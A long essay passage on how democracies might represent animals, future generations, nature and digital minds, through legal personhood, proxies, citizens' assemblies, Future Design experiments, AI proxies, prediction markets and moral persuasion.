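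In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the country's climate law left too much of the emissions cuts until after 2030, and so threatened the freedom of young people who had sued. Parliament tightened the law's targets within months. The court relied on the rights of people already alive, so the unborn benefited only because their interests overlapped with those of the young.

In 2022, Ecuador's Constitutional Court held that the constitutional rights of nature can protect an individual wild animal. The case concerned Estrellita, a woolly monkey that a librarian had kept at home for eighteen years. Officials enforcing a law meant to protect wildlife seized her and took her to a zoo, where she died within about a month. The court found that the officials had violated her rights by failing to consider her particular needs. The ruling came after her death, but it may help other monkeys.

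New Zealand's Whanganui River has permanent legal guardians. The Māori tribes of the river regard it as an ancestor, and they contested the Crown's control of it for more than a century. In 2017 Parliament settled their claims with a law that made the river a legal person, Te Awa Tupua. Two guardians act for it, one nominated by the tribes with interests in the river and the other by the Crown. The guardians can go to court in the river's name, and they look after the parts of the riverbed that the Crown used to own. Officials who make decisions about the river under many other laws must take its new status into account. The government also provided NZ$30 million for a fund to support the river's health.

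Legal personhood gives the guardians limited power. The law left existing water rights in place, including those of a hydroelectric scheme that diverts water from the river's headwaters, and it gives the guardians no general veto over new projects. Parliament could amend the law by an ordinary majority, although breaking a settlement with Māori would be politically damaging.

A river is also an odd ward because, on Vink's account, it has no experiences and therefore no interests. The eels in it are better candidates for moral patients, but a guardian of the river can want a healthy eel population and still accept that people catch eels. The arrangement is promising because people with a deep attachment to the river help to choose its guardians and can see how the guardians perform. Some charities care about hens, but none has a settlement like this with a government.

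### Gregory and Maheshwari's argument

In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gregory and Maheshwari argue that institutional longtermism cannot be democratic once somebody works out the machinery it needs. They do not object to ordinary planning for the future, such as building infrastructure or funding research. Their target is Schmidt and Barrett's attempt to reconcile democracy with institutions that give great weight to the very long term. They think such institutions need five features:

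- Permanence. A body that voters can abolish will not sustain projects that take a century, so it needs constitutional protection and guaranteed funding.
- Irreversibility. The body's decisions must last too, for instance because only a 90% majority can change them.
- Expert authority. Specialists in subjects like existential risk and population ethics must make binding decisions, because most voters and politicians cannot.
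- Insulation. Officials need long terms, perhaps twenty years, and protection from elections, budget cuts and protests, because living people pay the costs and may never see the benefits.
- Priority for future people. They will vastly outnumber us, so their interests must win when the two conflict.

Gregory and Maheshwari attribute four distinctive features to democracy: officials must regularly return to the voters to renew their power, later majorities can reverse earlier decisions, officials answer to people who live alongside them and share the consequences, and the future stays open to argument. They call this pattern democracy's "interval logic", since nobody's authority lasts beyond the next election without fresh approval.

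They then apply a "Substitution Test", replacing these features one at a time. A council with lifetime members replaces regular elections, a 90% rule replaces ordinary repeal, officials who answer to their own idea of posterity replace those who answer to the living, and a panel of AI safety experts with binding authority replaces open debate. They argue that a car with a new engine is still a car, but if you also replace the wheels, transmission, steering and frame, you are building something else. The resulting state could still hold elections, but voters could not use them to change its long-term direction.

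Gregory and Maheshwari accept that this might be a sacrifice worth making for human survival, but they object that longtermists want to call the result democratic. It would be hard to disagree with them if a state adopted all five features across most of its policies. The council of nine in the ethicists' charter comes close to such an arrangement.

### Does the long term need all five?

In a reply to the essay, a reader objects that a pure longtermist might want the five features but does not need them, since a policy that a bare majority can repeal may still do a lot of good. The reader adds that animal campaigners might also like laws that 90% of voters could not repeal, but that this does not make animal welfare incompatible with democracy.

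Permanence seems the easiest to do without, because institutions and laws can last a long time without special protection. Finland's Committee for the Future and many of the policies in Freitas-Groff's study have done so, but Israel's commissioner did not last.

The case for irreversibility is stronger where one lapse could be fatal. Suppose a safety rule prevents a catastrophe, and each new parliament has a 5% chance of dropping it. The chance that the rule survives 25 parliaments, or about a century, is 0.95^25, or 28%. If a supermajority requirement cuts the risk to 1% per parliament, the chance of survival rises to 78%. This calculation assumes that the rule is a good one, but entrenchment would protect a bad rule just as effectively. The reader who replied to Gregory and Maheshwari points out that future people will probably know better than we do how to improve the long term.

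Expert authority and insulation from elections do not always go together. John and MacAskill would insulate their chamber but choose most of its members by lot. Ekeli's rule needs neither experts nor insulation, because ordinary elected legislators use it. It also achieves less, and Gregory and Maheshwari could say that any design mild enough to stay democratic will fail when voters are determined to put themselves first. The evidence partly supports them, because voters passed modest protections for hens but rejected expensive ones.

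Future people take priority only if their influence grows in proportion to their numbers, which would let them outweigh the living. Institutional longtermism requires only that they get significant weight, which a state can give them without letting them win every conflict. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) offers a different response, arguing that longtermists have underestimated how well ordinary liberal institutions can manage the far future. If that is right, longtermists might focus on defending those institutions and have little need for any of the five features.

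So the argument works against the most ambitious form of institutional longtermism, but not against the view in general. It is also a problem for anyone who thinks majorities will keep neglecting moral patients unless somebody can overrule them.

### Courts and central banks

Democracies already have powerful officials whom voters cannot dismiss. American Supreme Court justices serve for life, and governors of the Federal Reserve have fourteen-year terms. Gregory and Maheshwari mention both bodies but argue that democratic choice disappears when a state extends such permanence to everything that longtermism covers. That seems right, but they do not say how many such bodies would be too many.

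Central banks are a poor model for guardians. Most voters want low inflation, so an independent bank protects a goal they share from politicians who are tempted to cut interest rates before an election. Many voters reject the goal of a council that bans cheap eggs. Voters can also see within a few years whether prices are stable, but nobody alive today will see whether a council served the people of 2300. Finally, legislatures can often take back a central bank's power. The British Parliament gave the Bank of England control of interest rates by an ordinary law in 1998 and could reverse that with another.

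Courts are a closer match, since they do protect unpopular minorities from majorities. Voters can overrule them, but sometimes only with great difficulty. The Supreme Court struck down a federal income tax in 1895, and Americans did not amend the Constitution to allow one until 1913. Amendments have become rarer. According to *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?*, Americans ratified fifteen in the first third of the Constitution's history, seven in the second and five in the third. They have ratified none since 1992. Few people conclude that the United States is not a democracy, although some think its constitution makes it less democratic. This is a reason to treat reversibility as a matter of degree.

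Courts show that a democracy can survive some entrenched and insulated power, but they are weaker evidence that such power would serve beings who cannot object to its mistakes. The people whom courts protect can usually sue, appeal and complain about the judges, whereas a court set up to protect hens would hear only from humans who claimed to speak for them.

### Three ways to amend the charter

The settlement assembly could give proxies the power to delay, block or command. Suppose it has ninety members, and thirty of them worry about the coalition's draft, which classes hens and digital workers as property.

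Under Ekeli's rule, extended to cover animals and digital minds, the thirty could postpone the charter until after an election. This might be enough, because the coalition included the clause mostly for lack of a reason not to, and two years of argument might provide one. But if voters just want cheap eggs, the new assembly will adopt the same charter. The delay would also be useless if the ships could leave in the meantime.

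A chamber of proxies with a veto could refuse the charter until the coalition removed the clause. But the veto would give it little leverage if the ships could leave without a charter, because the coalition could wait and the first settlers would write their own rules. So the chamber would also need the power to block the launch. Once the settlements existed, a similar chamber could veto laws that allowed new cruelty, but it could not end cruelty that the law already allowed. It might also block a law to protect digital workers if its members wrongly thought that those workers felt nothing.

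The ethicists' council of nine can strike down existing laws as well as veto new ones. If it could also write their replacements, it would have full power to command. It could then get every hen out of its cage on the first day, but it could also delete the digital workers to save electricity for the barns, which a veto would not allow.

### Delay, block or command

To compare these powers, suppose that a majority acting alone would cause 100 units of harm to beings without a vote. Of these, 20 would come from careless new laws that the majority would drop on a second look, 30 from new laws it is determined to pass, and 50 from existing practices such as battery farming. A proxy with good judgement would prevent 20 units of harm with the power to delay, 50 with the power to block, and all 100 with the power to command.

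An errant proxy uses the same powers badly. Suppose it causes 5 units of harm by delaying good laws, 40 by blocking them, and 200 by using its power of command to impose bad laws of its own.

| Power | Harm a good proxy prevents | Harm an errant proxy causes | Chance of a good proxy needed to break even | Best of the three when that chance is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 20 | 5 | 20% | 20% to 54% |
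| Block | 50 | 40 | 44% | 54% to 76% |
| Command | 100 | 200 | 67% | Above 76% |

Different numbers would move these thresholds but would probably not change their order, because powers that can prevent more harm can also cause more. The thresholds also depend on whether anyone can remove a bad proxy. If nobody can, and the harm from bad commands grows from 200 to 2,000 units, command beats blocking only when the chance of a good proxy is above 97.5%. Experts have badly misjudged who can suffer, so the assembly is unlikely to have good reason to be that confident in the nine. The numbers also leave out the wrong of denying settlers an equal say, which is greatest under command.

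The comparison changes when the majority wants to do something irreversible. A later chamber can usually allow a launch that an earlier one wrongly blocked, but nobody can call the ships back once the assembly has wrongly launched them. A veto limited to irreversible decisions would therefore prevent permanent mistakes, and the chamber's mistakes in using it would mostly be temporary. Taxes, schools and most other laws would be left to the voters. The veto would do nothing for hens in existing cages, and someone would have to rule on which decisions were irreversible. Blocking can also do permanent damage when waiting is dangerous. If the ships were carrying people away from a dying planet and a chamber held them back for the sake of the hens, everyone might die before the decision could be reversed.

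## Citizens' assemblies and stand-ins for the absent

Giving proxies votes or vetoes takes power from the majority. A milder approach asks ordinary people, chosen by lot or given a role to play, to consider absent beings, but leaves the final decision to elected politicians. This largely preserves everyone's equal say, but politicians can ignore the participants' conclusions.

### Futures assemblies

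John and MacAskill propose a "futures assembly", a permanent body of citizens chosen by lot whose only job is to advise the national government on behalf of future generations. It would have between 50 and 250 members, who would serve full time for about two years and earn roughly what a national legislator earns. They would choose their own topics, question experts and publish non-binding recommendations.

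A two-year term gives members time to learn a subject but leaves lobbyists little time to win them over. The high salary should make bribes less tempting and resignations rarer, and members' control of the agenda stops a government from keeping awkward subjects off it.

An assembly's size matters because a small random group can misrepresent the public by chance. Suppose that 45% of the public would support a carbon tax after hearing the evidence. An assembly of 50 would have a majority for the tax about one time in five, and an assembly of 250 about one time in twenty. The real error is probably larger, because most people who are invited decline, and those who accept may care more about the subject.

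John and MacAskill expect such an assembly to have almost as much authority as the public itself, so that a government would damage its reputation by ignoring it. They point to Ireland, where a citizens' assembly considered the constitutional ban on abortion and its work led to a 2018 referendum in which about 66% of voters chose to remove the ban. But women affected by the ban could vote in that referendum, and campaigners had opposed the ban for decades, whereas people born in 2300 cannot reward a government for listening to their assembly.

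Riedel's doubt about the upper house applies here too, since the members gain nothing by serving future generations well. Researchers in Japan have tested whether giving people the role of representing future generations is enough to make them serve those generations' interests.

### Speaking as someone from the future

The economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo developed Future Design, in which some participants in a discussion are asked to speak as "imaginary future generations". In *Negotiating with the future*, Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016) tried this with students, using the same game as the Kochi voting experiment. Groups of three had ten minutes to agree whether to take a larger sum, at later groups' expense, or a smaller one, and how to divide the money among themselves. Each chain had five groups, and in seven of the twelve chains one member of every group had to negotiate on behalf of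 later groups. That member was paid from the same pot as the others, so taking the smaller sum cost them money too.

Groups with a representative of the future chose the smaller sum 60% of the time (21 of 35), compared with 28% (7 of 25) for ordinary groups. By the end of the discussion, 70% of the representatives and 54% of the people they were negotiating with favoured the smaller sum, compared with 28% of people in ordinary groups. The representatives therefore seem to have persuaded others as well as adding their own votes.

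Representatives made the most difference in groups with less generous members. Kamijo and colleagues used a questionnaire to identify students who generally care about other people's outcomes. Among groups with at least one member who did not fit this description, 13 of the 21 with a representative chose the smaller sum, compared with none of the nine without one. When all three members were generous, the representative made little difference.

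The 60 decisions are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because each group could see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen. Comparing the twelve chains is safer. If the role had no effect, there would be about a 3% chance that five chains picked at random from the twelve would do as badly as the five ordinary ones did, so the comparison still favours a real effect. Kamijo and colleagues add that Japanese students may have wanted to please the professors running the experiment, and that one person has unusual influence in a group of three. To match that ratio, thirty of the settlement assembly's ninety members would have to speak for later settlers.

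The game also doesn't test whether people can work out what future interests are, since everyone knew that later groups would want more yen. It does show that a role can motivate people to defend those interests.

Later studies are mostly encouraging. *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* (Shahen, Kotani and Saijo, 2021) used a one-player version of the game. Players first imagined belonging to the next generation and making a request to the present one, then returned to the present and decided. *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax* (Kuo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this made players 15.8% more likely to choose the sustainable option. Kuo and colleagues ran their own survey experiment in Taiwan in 2021, with 950 valid responses. Half the respondents answered questions about the lives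 of future people and took on the role of one. This raised the probability of choosing a carbon tax over the existing scheme by 11%, although nobody had to pay the tax.

Kuo and colleagues also describe two weaker results. In *Intergenerational sustainability dilemma and the degree of capitalism in societies*, Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo (2017) found that imaginary future people had a significant effect on the game in rural areas of Bangladesh but little in cities. In an experiment by Shaw and colleagues, playing the role did not make people more willing to donate to environmental organisations. The method may work less well where people are used to competing, or where they must give up their own money without knowing that others will do the same.

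### Water pipes in Yahaba

The town of Yahaba in northern Japan has used Future Design since 2015. For six months, residents worked in four groups, two speaking as themselves and two as future residents, and then negotiated a joint plan for reviving the town. Hara reports in *Application of Future Design to Policies* that the plan included more than half of the measures the future residents had proposed. The town opened a Future Strategy Office in 2019. In 2023, twenty officials reviewed its urban master plan in the same way, with those playing future residents wearing yellow coats. Hara helps develop the method, so an outside evaluation would be more persuasive.

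Yahaba's experience with water charges suggests that the role-playing may account for only part of the effect. Ritsuji Yoshioka, a town official, writes in an article for the Japan Economic Foundation that the town collected the views of 954 people, who wanted lower charges but also safe, good-tasting water. A smaller group then joined workshops, toured the purification plants and learned how badly the pipes had aged. Before anyone had asked them to imagine being someone else, they came to support higher charges and proposed adding 200 yen to the fees.

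The extra 200 yen would have paid for only a few hundred metres of new pipe. When workshop members later spoke as residents of 2060, they discussed how to fund replacing the pipes every 70 years and raised new matters such as road repairs. Information seems to have made them willing to pay, and the role may have made them look further ahead. But there was no comparison group, so further workshops without the role might have done the same.

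Osaka University's *Adopting the perspective of Imaginary Future Generations (IFGs) will change the public* (2025) reports that people's views on raising water charges changed significantly when they considered the question as future residents. But they may have been giving the answers they thought a future resident would be expected to give.

About six months after one Yahaba workshop, participants who had played future people told interviewers that they felt no conflict between the role and their own point of view. This is an encouraging sign that the effect may last. It also suggests that they imagined future people much like themselves. That may be reasonable for decisions about water pipes, but it would be a poor way to imagine a hen, or a digital worker that may or may not feel anything.

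### Assemblies on animals and nature

In 2025 the RSPCA, an animal charity, commissioned a citizens' assembly on animal welfare. According to RSPCA's *Animal Futures*, the assembly's 44 members matched the population of England and Wales demographically and heard from 18 experts on subjects including farming and the moral status of animals. They recommended banning cages for all livestock, holding imported animal products to British welfare standards and banning the shooting of animals for sport. RSPCA's *Citizens' Assembly urges UK Government to act on animal welfare pledges* (2025) explains that they also wanted meat packaging to carry codes linking to photographs of how the animals lived, similar to the pictures on cigarette packets. Farming News' *RSPCA* adds that they called for an end to lower-welfare farming by 2035.

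That deadline is much earlier than the one in the Swiss initiative on factory farming, which voters rejected. The charity says members became more passionate as they learned how farmers treat animals, and several changed their diets. If so, some of the neglect of animals comes from ignorance, which an assembly can reduce.

There are reasons to be cautious about the assembly's recommendations. The RSPCA was already campaigning against cages, and an assembly paid for by egg producers might have heard different experts. The members could recommend expensive reforms without having to persuade anyone to pay for them. With only 44 members, support for a proposal could, by chance alone, differ from support among the wider public by up to about 15 percentage points.

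The British government published an animal welfare strategy for England on 22 December 2025. The environment secretary, Emma Reynolds, promised "the most ambitious reforms to animal welfare in a generation" (*Emma Reynolds*, 2026). The strategy included moving away from cages for laying hens, as the assembly had wanted, but charities had been asking for that for years, so the assembly may have made no difference. According to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation, the assembly partly achieved its intended impact, and "stakeholder organizations", not the government, are putting changes into effect.

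Ireland's assembly on biodiversity loss had more official backing, since parliament had asked for it. In April 2023 the government promised to respond comprehensively after a parliamentary committee had considered the assembly's recommendations (Houses of the Oireachtas, 2023). The Government of Ireland's *Report on Citizens’ Assembly on Biodiversity Loss & Children and Young People's* responds to all 159 recommendations, and to 58 calls to action from a separate assembly of children and young people.

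It is easier for a government to respond to an assembly's recommendation than to adopt it. In one of its boldest recommendations, the assembly proposed a referendum on protecting nature in the constitution. The government held referendums on family and care in March 2024, but not on nature. By contrast, the abortion referendum took place within a year of the report from the assembly that had considered abortion. Politicians may have had many reasons for the difference, but one is probably that the people who wanted the abortion law changed could vote.

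### An AI proxy for hens

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an extract from a book on AI and democracy, suggests that AI systems could also speak, but not vote, for children, animals and future generations when legislatures discuss policy. An AI proxy for hens could read every bill, including those that affect hens indirectly, such as a tax on grain, which a commissioner with a small staff cannot do.

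Researchers have already tried to build AI proxies for human voters. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) reviews systems that learn a person's political views and predict what she would think of policies she has not seen. In a project by Fish and colleagues, a language model drafted statements to represent participants' views on abortion policy, and 84% of the participants said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

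That check is possible because people can read a statement and say whether it is right. AI Frontiers similarly suggests that a voter could correct her proxy's mistakes and tell it how often to consult her. Hens can never correct what is said on their behalf, and people born in 2300 could do so only after the decisions had been made.

An AI proxy for hens would instead need a model of what is good or bad for them, which could draw on research into pain, behaviour and disease. It would also need a decision rule that turns the model's estimates into a recommendation. Suppose a parliament is choosing between three laws, and the model produces these invented estimates of welfare, where a negative number means a life of more suffering than pleasure:

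| Law | Number of hens | Hens with good lives | Hens with bad lives | Average welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barns | 1,000,000 | 95%, at +2 each | 5%, at −8 each | 1.5 | 1,500,000 |
| Free range | 500,000 | 90%, at +4 each | 10%, at −10 each | 2.6 | 1,300,000 |
| No egg farming | 0 | None | None | None | 0 |

Proxies that use the same facts about hens can make different recommendations if they have different aims. A proxy that maximises average welfare recommends free-range farming. One that maximises total welfare recommends barns, because there would be more hens. One that only tries to minimise suffering recommends ending egg farming.

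Small changes to the model can also affect the comparison. The free-range hens with bad lives might be those that foxes attack. If their lives scored −30 in the model instead of −10, the average for free range would fall to 0.6, and barns would have higher average and total welfare.

Whoever sets the proxy's rule and model largely decides what it will say. This might be the company that trained the system, since developers already choose their AI models' values. A majority that wanted cheap eggs might pick a model in which cages do hens little harm. For a digital mind like Emma, a proxy trained by her owner would be especially dangerous.

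A citizens' assembly could choose the rule after hearing from scientists and philosophers, then publish both the rule and the model. Anyone who disagreed could rerun the calculation under a different rule. The parliament could also hear several AI proxies with different rules, as it might hear two rival proxies for deer. In either case, the AI would be applying human judgements about what matters, so presenting its recommendation as the hens' own opinion would be misleading.

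### Can an AI proxy make a decision legitimate?

Lazar and Manuali argue that language models "should be kept well clear of formal democratic decision-making processes". They think some parts of democracy are valuable in themselves, so automating them loses something even if the decisions stay the same. They also argue that people who disagree deeply need fair and transparent procedures for settling their conflicts, and that a system that predicts a consensus is no substitute. They see a better role for AI in the wider public debate, where people look for information and hold leaders to account.

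The point about the intrinsic value of taking part in government applies mainly to humans. A citizen who lets software vote for her gives up some of that value, but a hen could never take part. Fair procedures are still needed, because a law on cages also binds farmers and shoppers. They could reasonably object if a program's calculation decided the law and they had no chance to dispute its assumptions.

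Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, reach a similar conclusion about systems that summarise what a group of people wants. They argue that no collective will exists independently of the method used to find it, so every summary depends on choices that its designers rarely make explicit. They would treat the results as compasses that suggest a direction, and warn against using them to make binding decisions or to justify decisions politicians have already taken. They also think citizens should be able to recognise themselves in any picture of what they collectively want, but no comparable check exists for a picture of what hens want.

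These objections do not rule out using an AI proxy as an expert witness. It could point out in a debate that a new building rule would leave hens without nests, and legislators could question it. Like the advisory committees, though, it could be ignored by a majority.

### The extrapolated will of all sentient beings

A much more ambitious idea is to give an AI power as well as a hearing. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", in which a very capable AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better, and act on the wishes they would then share. The philosopher Adrià Moret argues that there are strong reasons, though perhaps not decisive ones, to extrapolate the wishes of all sentient beings instead. An AI that considered only humans could cause suffering on an enormous scale if better-informed humans still cared little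 about animals or digital minds.

One critic objected that Moret had assumed what he needed to prove. Someone who thinks that only human suffering matters morally, the critic argued, will see no reason to extrapolate the wishes of pigs and won't be persuaded by an argument from premises she rejects. Moret replied that he was writing for people who already accept that sentient beings deserve moral consideration. He also pointed out that arguments do change minds, as those in Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* did for many readers.

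The reply is fair, because an argument can show what follows from a belief without proving the belief. But the critic's alternative has the same problem. Designing an AI to extrapolate only human wishes presupposes that animals have no claim to be included, much as holding a vote on who belongs to the demos presupposes an answer about who may vote. Neither version is neutral, so either is hard to justify to people who reject its starting point. This matters a great deal if the AI will enforce the result on everybody.

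The critic also worried that an AI might replace us with ants if it gave each ant anything like a human's weight, because an ant needs roughly one ten-millionth of the resources a human does. Moret answered that giving ants some consideration does not mean giving them equal consideration, but he came to regard the worry as more pressing. Before a system of this kind starts, somebody has to decide whom to include and how much weight to give them.

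It is also unclear what a hen would want if it knew more and reasoned better. If it understood farming, death and constitutional law, its mind would be little like a real hen's, and its opinions would depend on how the programmers had improved it. The problem is milder for young children, because most of them grow up and we have some idea of what they come to want.

Even if all these problems could be solved, a machine would be ruling as a guardian. It would take every sentient being into account, but none of them could remove it if it misjudged them. It would be less dangerous to have the AI publish its best guess about what animals would want and let legislators decide, though the guess would still depend on the programmers' assumptions.

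### Betting on the verdict of 2045

We could instead try to predict how later generations will judge us. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has suggested subsidising markets in which people bet on the results of future surveys. For example, a survey in 2045 might ask whether we did too much or too little about climate change between 2015 and 2025. If traders think most respondents are 70% likely to say "too little", a contract that pays $1 for that result should cost about 70 cents. A legislator could then cite the price to colleagues as evidence that our grandchildren will probably think we did too little.

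Without a subsidy, few people would tie up their money for so long. If traders could earn 5% a year elsewhere, a dollar in 20 years would be worth about 38 cents to them now, and they would pay about 26 cents for the same contract. The market's operator could avoid this discount by investing the stakes and adding the returns to the payout.

Surveys in 2045 would record only what humans think, but traders could also bet on measures of animals' welfare, or on what experts in 2045 will believe about it. These bets may add little to decisions about cages, since we already know that hens suffer in them and the main obstacle is a lack of political will. They could help more with digital minds, because later scientists may know much more than we do about which systems can feel.

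Even accurate forecasts of this kind would have a weakness, because our choices shape the people who will judge those choices, as the charter would shape the settlers' grandchildren. For example, a dictator who controlled the schools could count on later generations to judge him favourably.

A forecast would be more informative to the assembly if it predicted that people would condemn a practice even after growing up with it and benefiting from it. Many people in countries that grew rich partly through slavery now condemn it. If forecasters expected settlers raised on cheap eggs to be ashamed of keeping hens in cages, the assembly would have a good reason to doubt the coalition's draft and an even better reason to make the draft easy to amend.

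## Persuasion, delay and bargaining

The most direct solution proposed in the informal debate that produced the dilemma is to persuade mainstream political coalitions to care about all sentient beings before they make irreversible decisions. If the settlement assembly's majority coalition came to care about hens and digital workers before the ships left, the assembly would need neither a council nor a veto, and nobody would lose an equal say. The proposal combines a campaign to change public opinion about animals, far larger than leafleting, with a pause that gives society time to think. Another approach is to assume that many people will never care and to offer them something they want in exchange.

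### Widening the moral circle

Campaigners call the goal moral circle expansion. A moral circle contains the beings that a person or a society cares about for their own sake. The Victorian historian W. E. H. Lecky described benevolence as a circle that first takes in the family, then spreads to a class, a nation, all humanity and finally the animal world. Peter Singer used the image in his 1981 book *The Expanding Circle*. *The hidden complexities of “moral circles”* warns that moral concern has not grown so neatly. In many places people now care less about their ancestors than they once did. More concern for one group may also do little for another, so a public that had learned to care about hens might still not care about software.

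The essay also separates attitudes from behaviour. In its examples, John thinks animals do not matter, but he is vegan because he believes that cruelty to animals makes people crueller to each other. Mary thinks animals matter but finds it too much effort to stop eating them. The essay tentatively treats attitudes as the better target. Whoever makes the big decisions in the far future will probably know more than we do and have more control over their surroundings, so their actions will depend more on what they care about. But they might be a small elite or AI systems rather than ordinary voters, in which case decades spent persuading the public could achieve little.

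### Diets and votes

Much of the research on persuading people about animals has measured what they eat. *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem* (Green, Smith and Mathur, 2025) combined 41 studies that tested 112 ways of getting people to eat fewer animal products, on about 87,000 people. The average effect was 0.07 standard deviations. If diets follow a bell curve, a typical person who received one of these appeals ate fewer animal products than about 53% of those who did not, compared with 50% if the appeals had no effect.

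A summary for a general audience, *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem*, is also pessimistic. In the discussion below it, one of the researchers says that 95 of the 112 results were statistically indistinguishable from zero, and that rigorous trials published by animal charities showed a small backlash on average. Appeals to eat less red and processed meat had a larger effect, 0.25 standard deviations, but people who replace beef with chicken may cause more suffering, because it takes many chickens to supply as much meat as one cow. According to *Can we do useful meta-analysis?*, outside evaluators found important limitations in the analysis, so the exact figures are uncertain. In *The “Eat Less Meat” one-month challenge*, however, French students who pledged to cut down on meat changed their habits more than a comparison group did, and three months later their concern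 for animal welfare had still risen more.

The dilemma only requires voters who will support better laws, so these results are less discouraging than they would be if the aim were a vegetarian public. Mary could vote to ban cages without changing what she eats, and many Californians seem to have done this.

There is less evidence on votes. Mechtenberg, Perino and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Signaling in Voting*, studied more than 1,000 Swiss voters before a 2018 referendum on subsidies for farmers who let their cows keep their horns. They told some voters, truthfully, that research links kindness to animals with kindness to people. Those voters were no more likely than the others to choose to read the arguments for the subsidy, but they agreed more with those arguments and more often said afterwards that they had voted for the subsidy.

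The message seems to have worked by letting people think well of themselves, so it may not have improved anyone's judgement. The experiment also relied on self-reported votes. The proposal lost, with 45.3% in favour, even though it would have cost taxpayers nothing. In an official survey after the vote, 51% of No voters agreed that the proposal would support the dignity of farm animals. They had apparently accepted the moral point but voted against the policy, many because they disliked the subsidy.

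Other Swiss campaigns have done no better. Mechtenberg and colleagues list votes since 1989 on animal testing, factory farming and legal rights for animals, all of which the campaigners lost. In 2026 the Swiss voted on a proposal that the government promote plant-based food (Jaberg, 2026, *The food security initiative*). Cooperativa's *Suiza rechazó en referéndum limitar producción y consumo de alimentos de origen* (2026) reports that 72.52% voted against it.

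American campaigners have had more success with narrower demands. *A Decade of Progress toward Ending the Intensive Confinement of Farm Animals* describes how Arizona's voters restricted gestation crates, the narrow cages that hold pregnant pigs. Smithfield Foods, the country's largest pork producer, then announced in January 2007 that it would phase out the crates on its own farms within ten years, and the legislatures of Oregon and Colorado soon banned them. A vote in one state can evidently change what companies and politicians do elsewhere, even when public opinion changes little.

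Candidates may also lose fewer votes by supporting animal welfare than they expect. *Messaging Impacts Public Perspectives Towards Fur Farming in the Northeastern United States* found that 43.1% of people surveyed would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported a ban on selling fur, and 13.9% would be less likely to. Few people buy fur, though, and voters might respond differently to a proposed ban on selling bacon.

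### Campaigns run by chatbots

AI systems could make a very large campaign affordable. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (2026) compared several kinds of conversation, including role-play and correcting false beliefs, and found no clear difference in how much each changed people's perceptions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), people exchanged two to ten messages with a leading model and then could sign a real petition. If such conversations can lead people to sign petitions as well as change their opinions, they avoid a common weakness of persuasion, which is that it often changes opinions without changing actions.

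None of this research concerned animals, and the other side could use the same tool. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a chatbot arguing for leniency lowered people's average rating of how immoral certain acts were from 7.5 to 7.1, and that the average was 7.0 at a follow-up up to two weeks later. That group had only 47 people. All began with ratings above the midpoint, so some ratings would probably have fallen anyway. Still, if a chatbot can make people more lenient, egg producers could pay for one that makes people more comfortable with cages.

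### Is there time?

The case for persuasion depends on how soon the irreversible decisions will come. In 2022, 37% of Swiss voters supported ending factory farming. If that share rose by half a percentage point a year, it would reach 50% in 2048, and after the campaigners' proposed 25-year transition, the last factory farm would close in 2073. Experts surveyed by Caviola and Saad thought digital minds were as likely as not to exist by 2050.

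Even this schedule may be optimistic, because support does not reliably grow. A Swiss initiative against "animal factories" won about 49% of the vote in 1989, more than its successor won 33 years later. The comparison is loose, since the earlier proposal was also meant to help small farmers.

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that much past moral progress happened because mistreated people protested, went on strike and built movements. Hens and digital minds may be unable to do the same, so the history of civil rights is a weak guide to how fast concern for them will spread.

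Persuasion can still be useful, because changing the minds of a few dozen assembly members is much easier than changing a nation's. A campaign aimed at the people writing a charter could succeed long before the public agreed with it, though later settlers might undo any part of the charter that could be amended.

### The long reflection

If persuasion takes longer than the available time, people could postpone the decisions. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have suggested this for the whole of civilisation. In his book *The Precipice*, Ord proposes that humanity first reach "existential security", a state in which the risk of extinction or permanent collapse is low and stays low. People would then work out what they value during a long reflection, and would start trying to achieve humanity's potential only after that.

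The argument starts from how often thoughtful people have been badly wrong. In interviews gathered by MichaelA (2020) in *Quotes about the long reflection*, MacAskill gives the example of Aristotle, who was clever and morally serious but defended slavery. We are probably making equally serious mistakes. MacAskill imagines ten billion people spending 10,000 years debating what matters, and elsewhere mentions a million years. If civilisation could last a billion years, 10,000 years is 0.001% of that time, and people often spend a larger share of their lives choosing a career.

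During the pause, MacAskill would suspend settling the stars and building civilisation in one particular direction, but he would welcome more knowledge, intelligence and empathy, which seem good on almost any moral view. Ord thinks that genetically altering human beings also requires great confidence first. MacAskill thinks it would be reckless to tell a very capable AI to find out what is right and then do it. AI systems could supply arguments while people made the judgements, at least at first.

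It is less clear what would end the reflection. Ord says that before each irreversible step we should be sufficiently confident of the broad shape of our goal. MacAskill hopes that well-informed people with plenty of time would converge on an answer. If they did not, he suggests a compromise in which different parts of the universe go to different values. He has also said that the structure of the process needs a lot more work. That structure would matter a good deal for hens and digital minds, since the ten billion debaters are all people.

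### Who would keep the peace for 10,000 years?

In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, Robin Hanson attacks the proposal. He argues that large changes rarely come from one dramatic decision. They build up from many small choices that happen to point the same way, and within a few decades they are extremely hard to reverse. A government that wanted to prevent all irreversible change would therefore have to control far more of life than one that only wanted to prevent nuclear war.

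Ord does not want a world state of this kind, which he fears could become totalitarian or lock in bad values. He would prefer the bare minimum of binding international rules. Hanson replies, in effect, that the minimum needed for a long reflection is very large. Hanson also worries that the reflection might never end, because people who grew up in a static world might come to see it as ideal, and because a small group could prolong the pause forever if ending it took a strong consensus.

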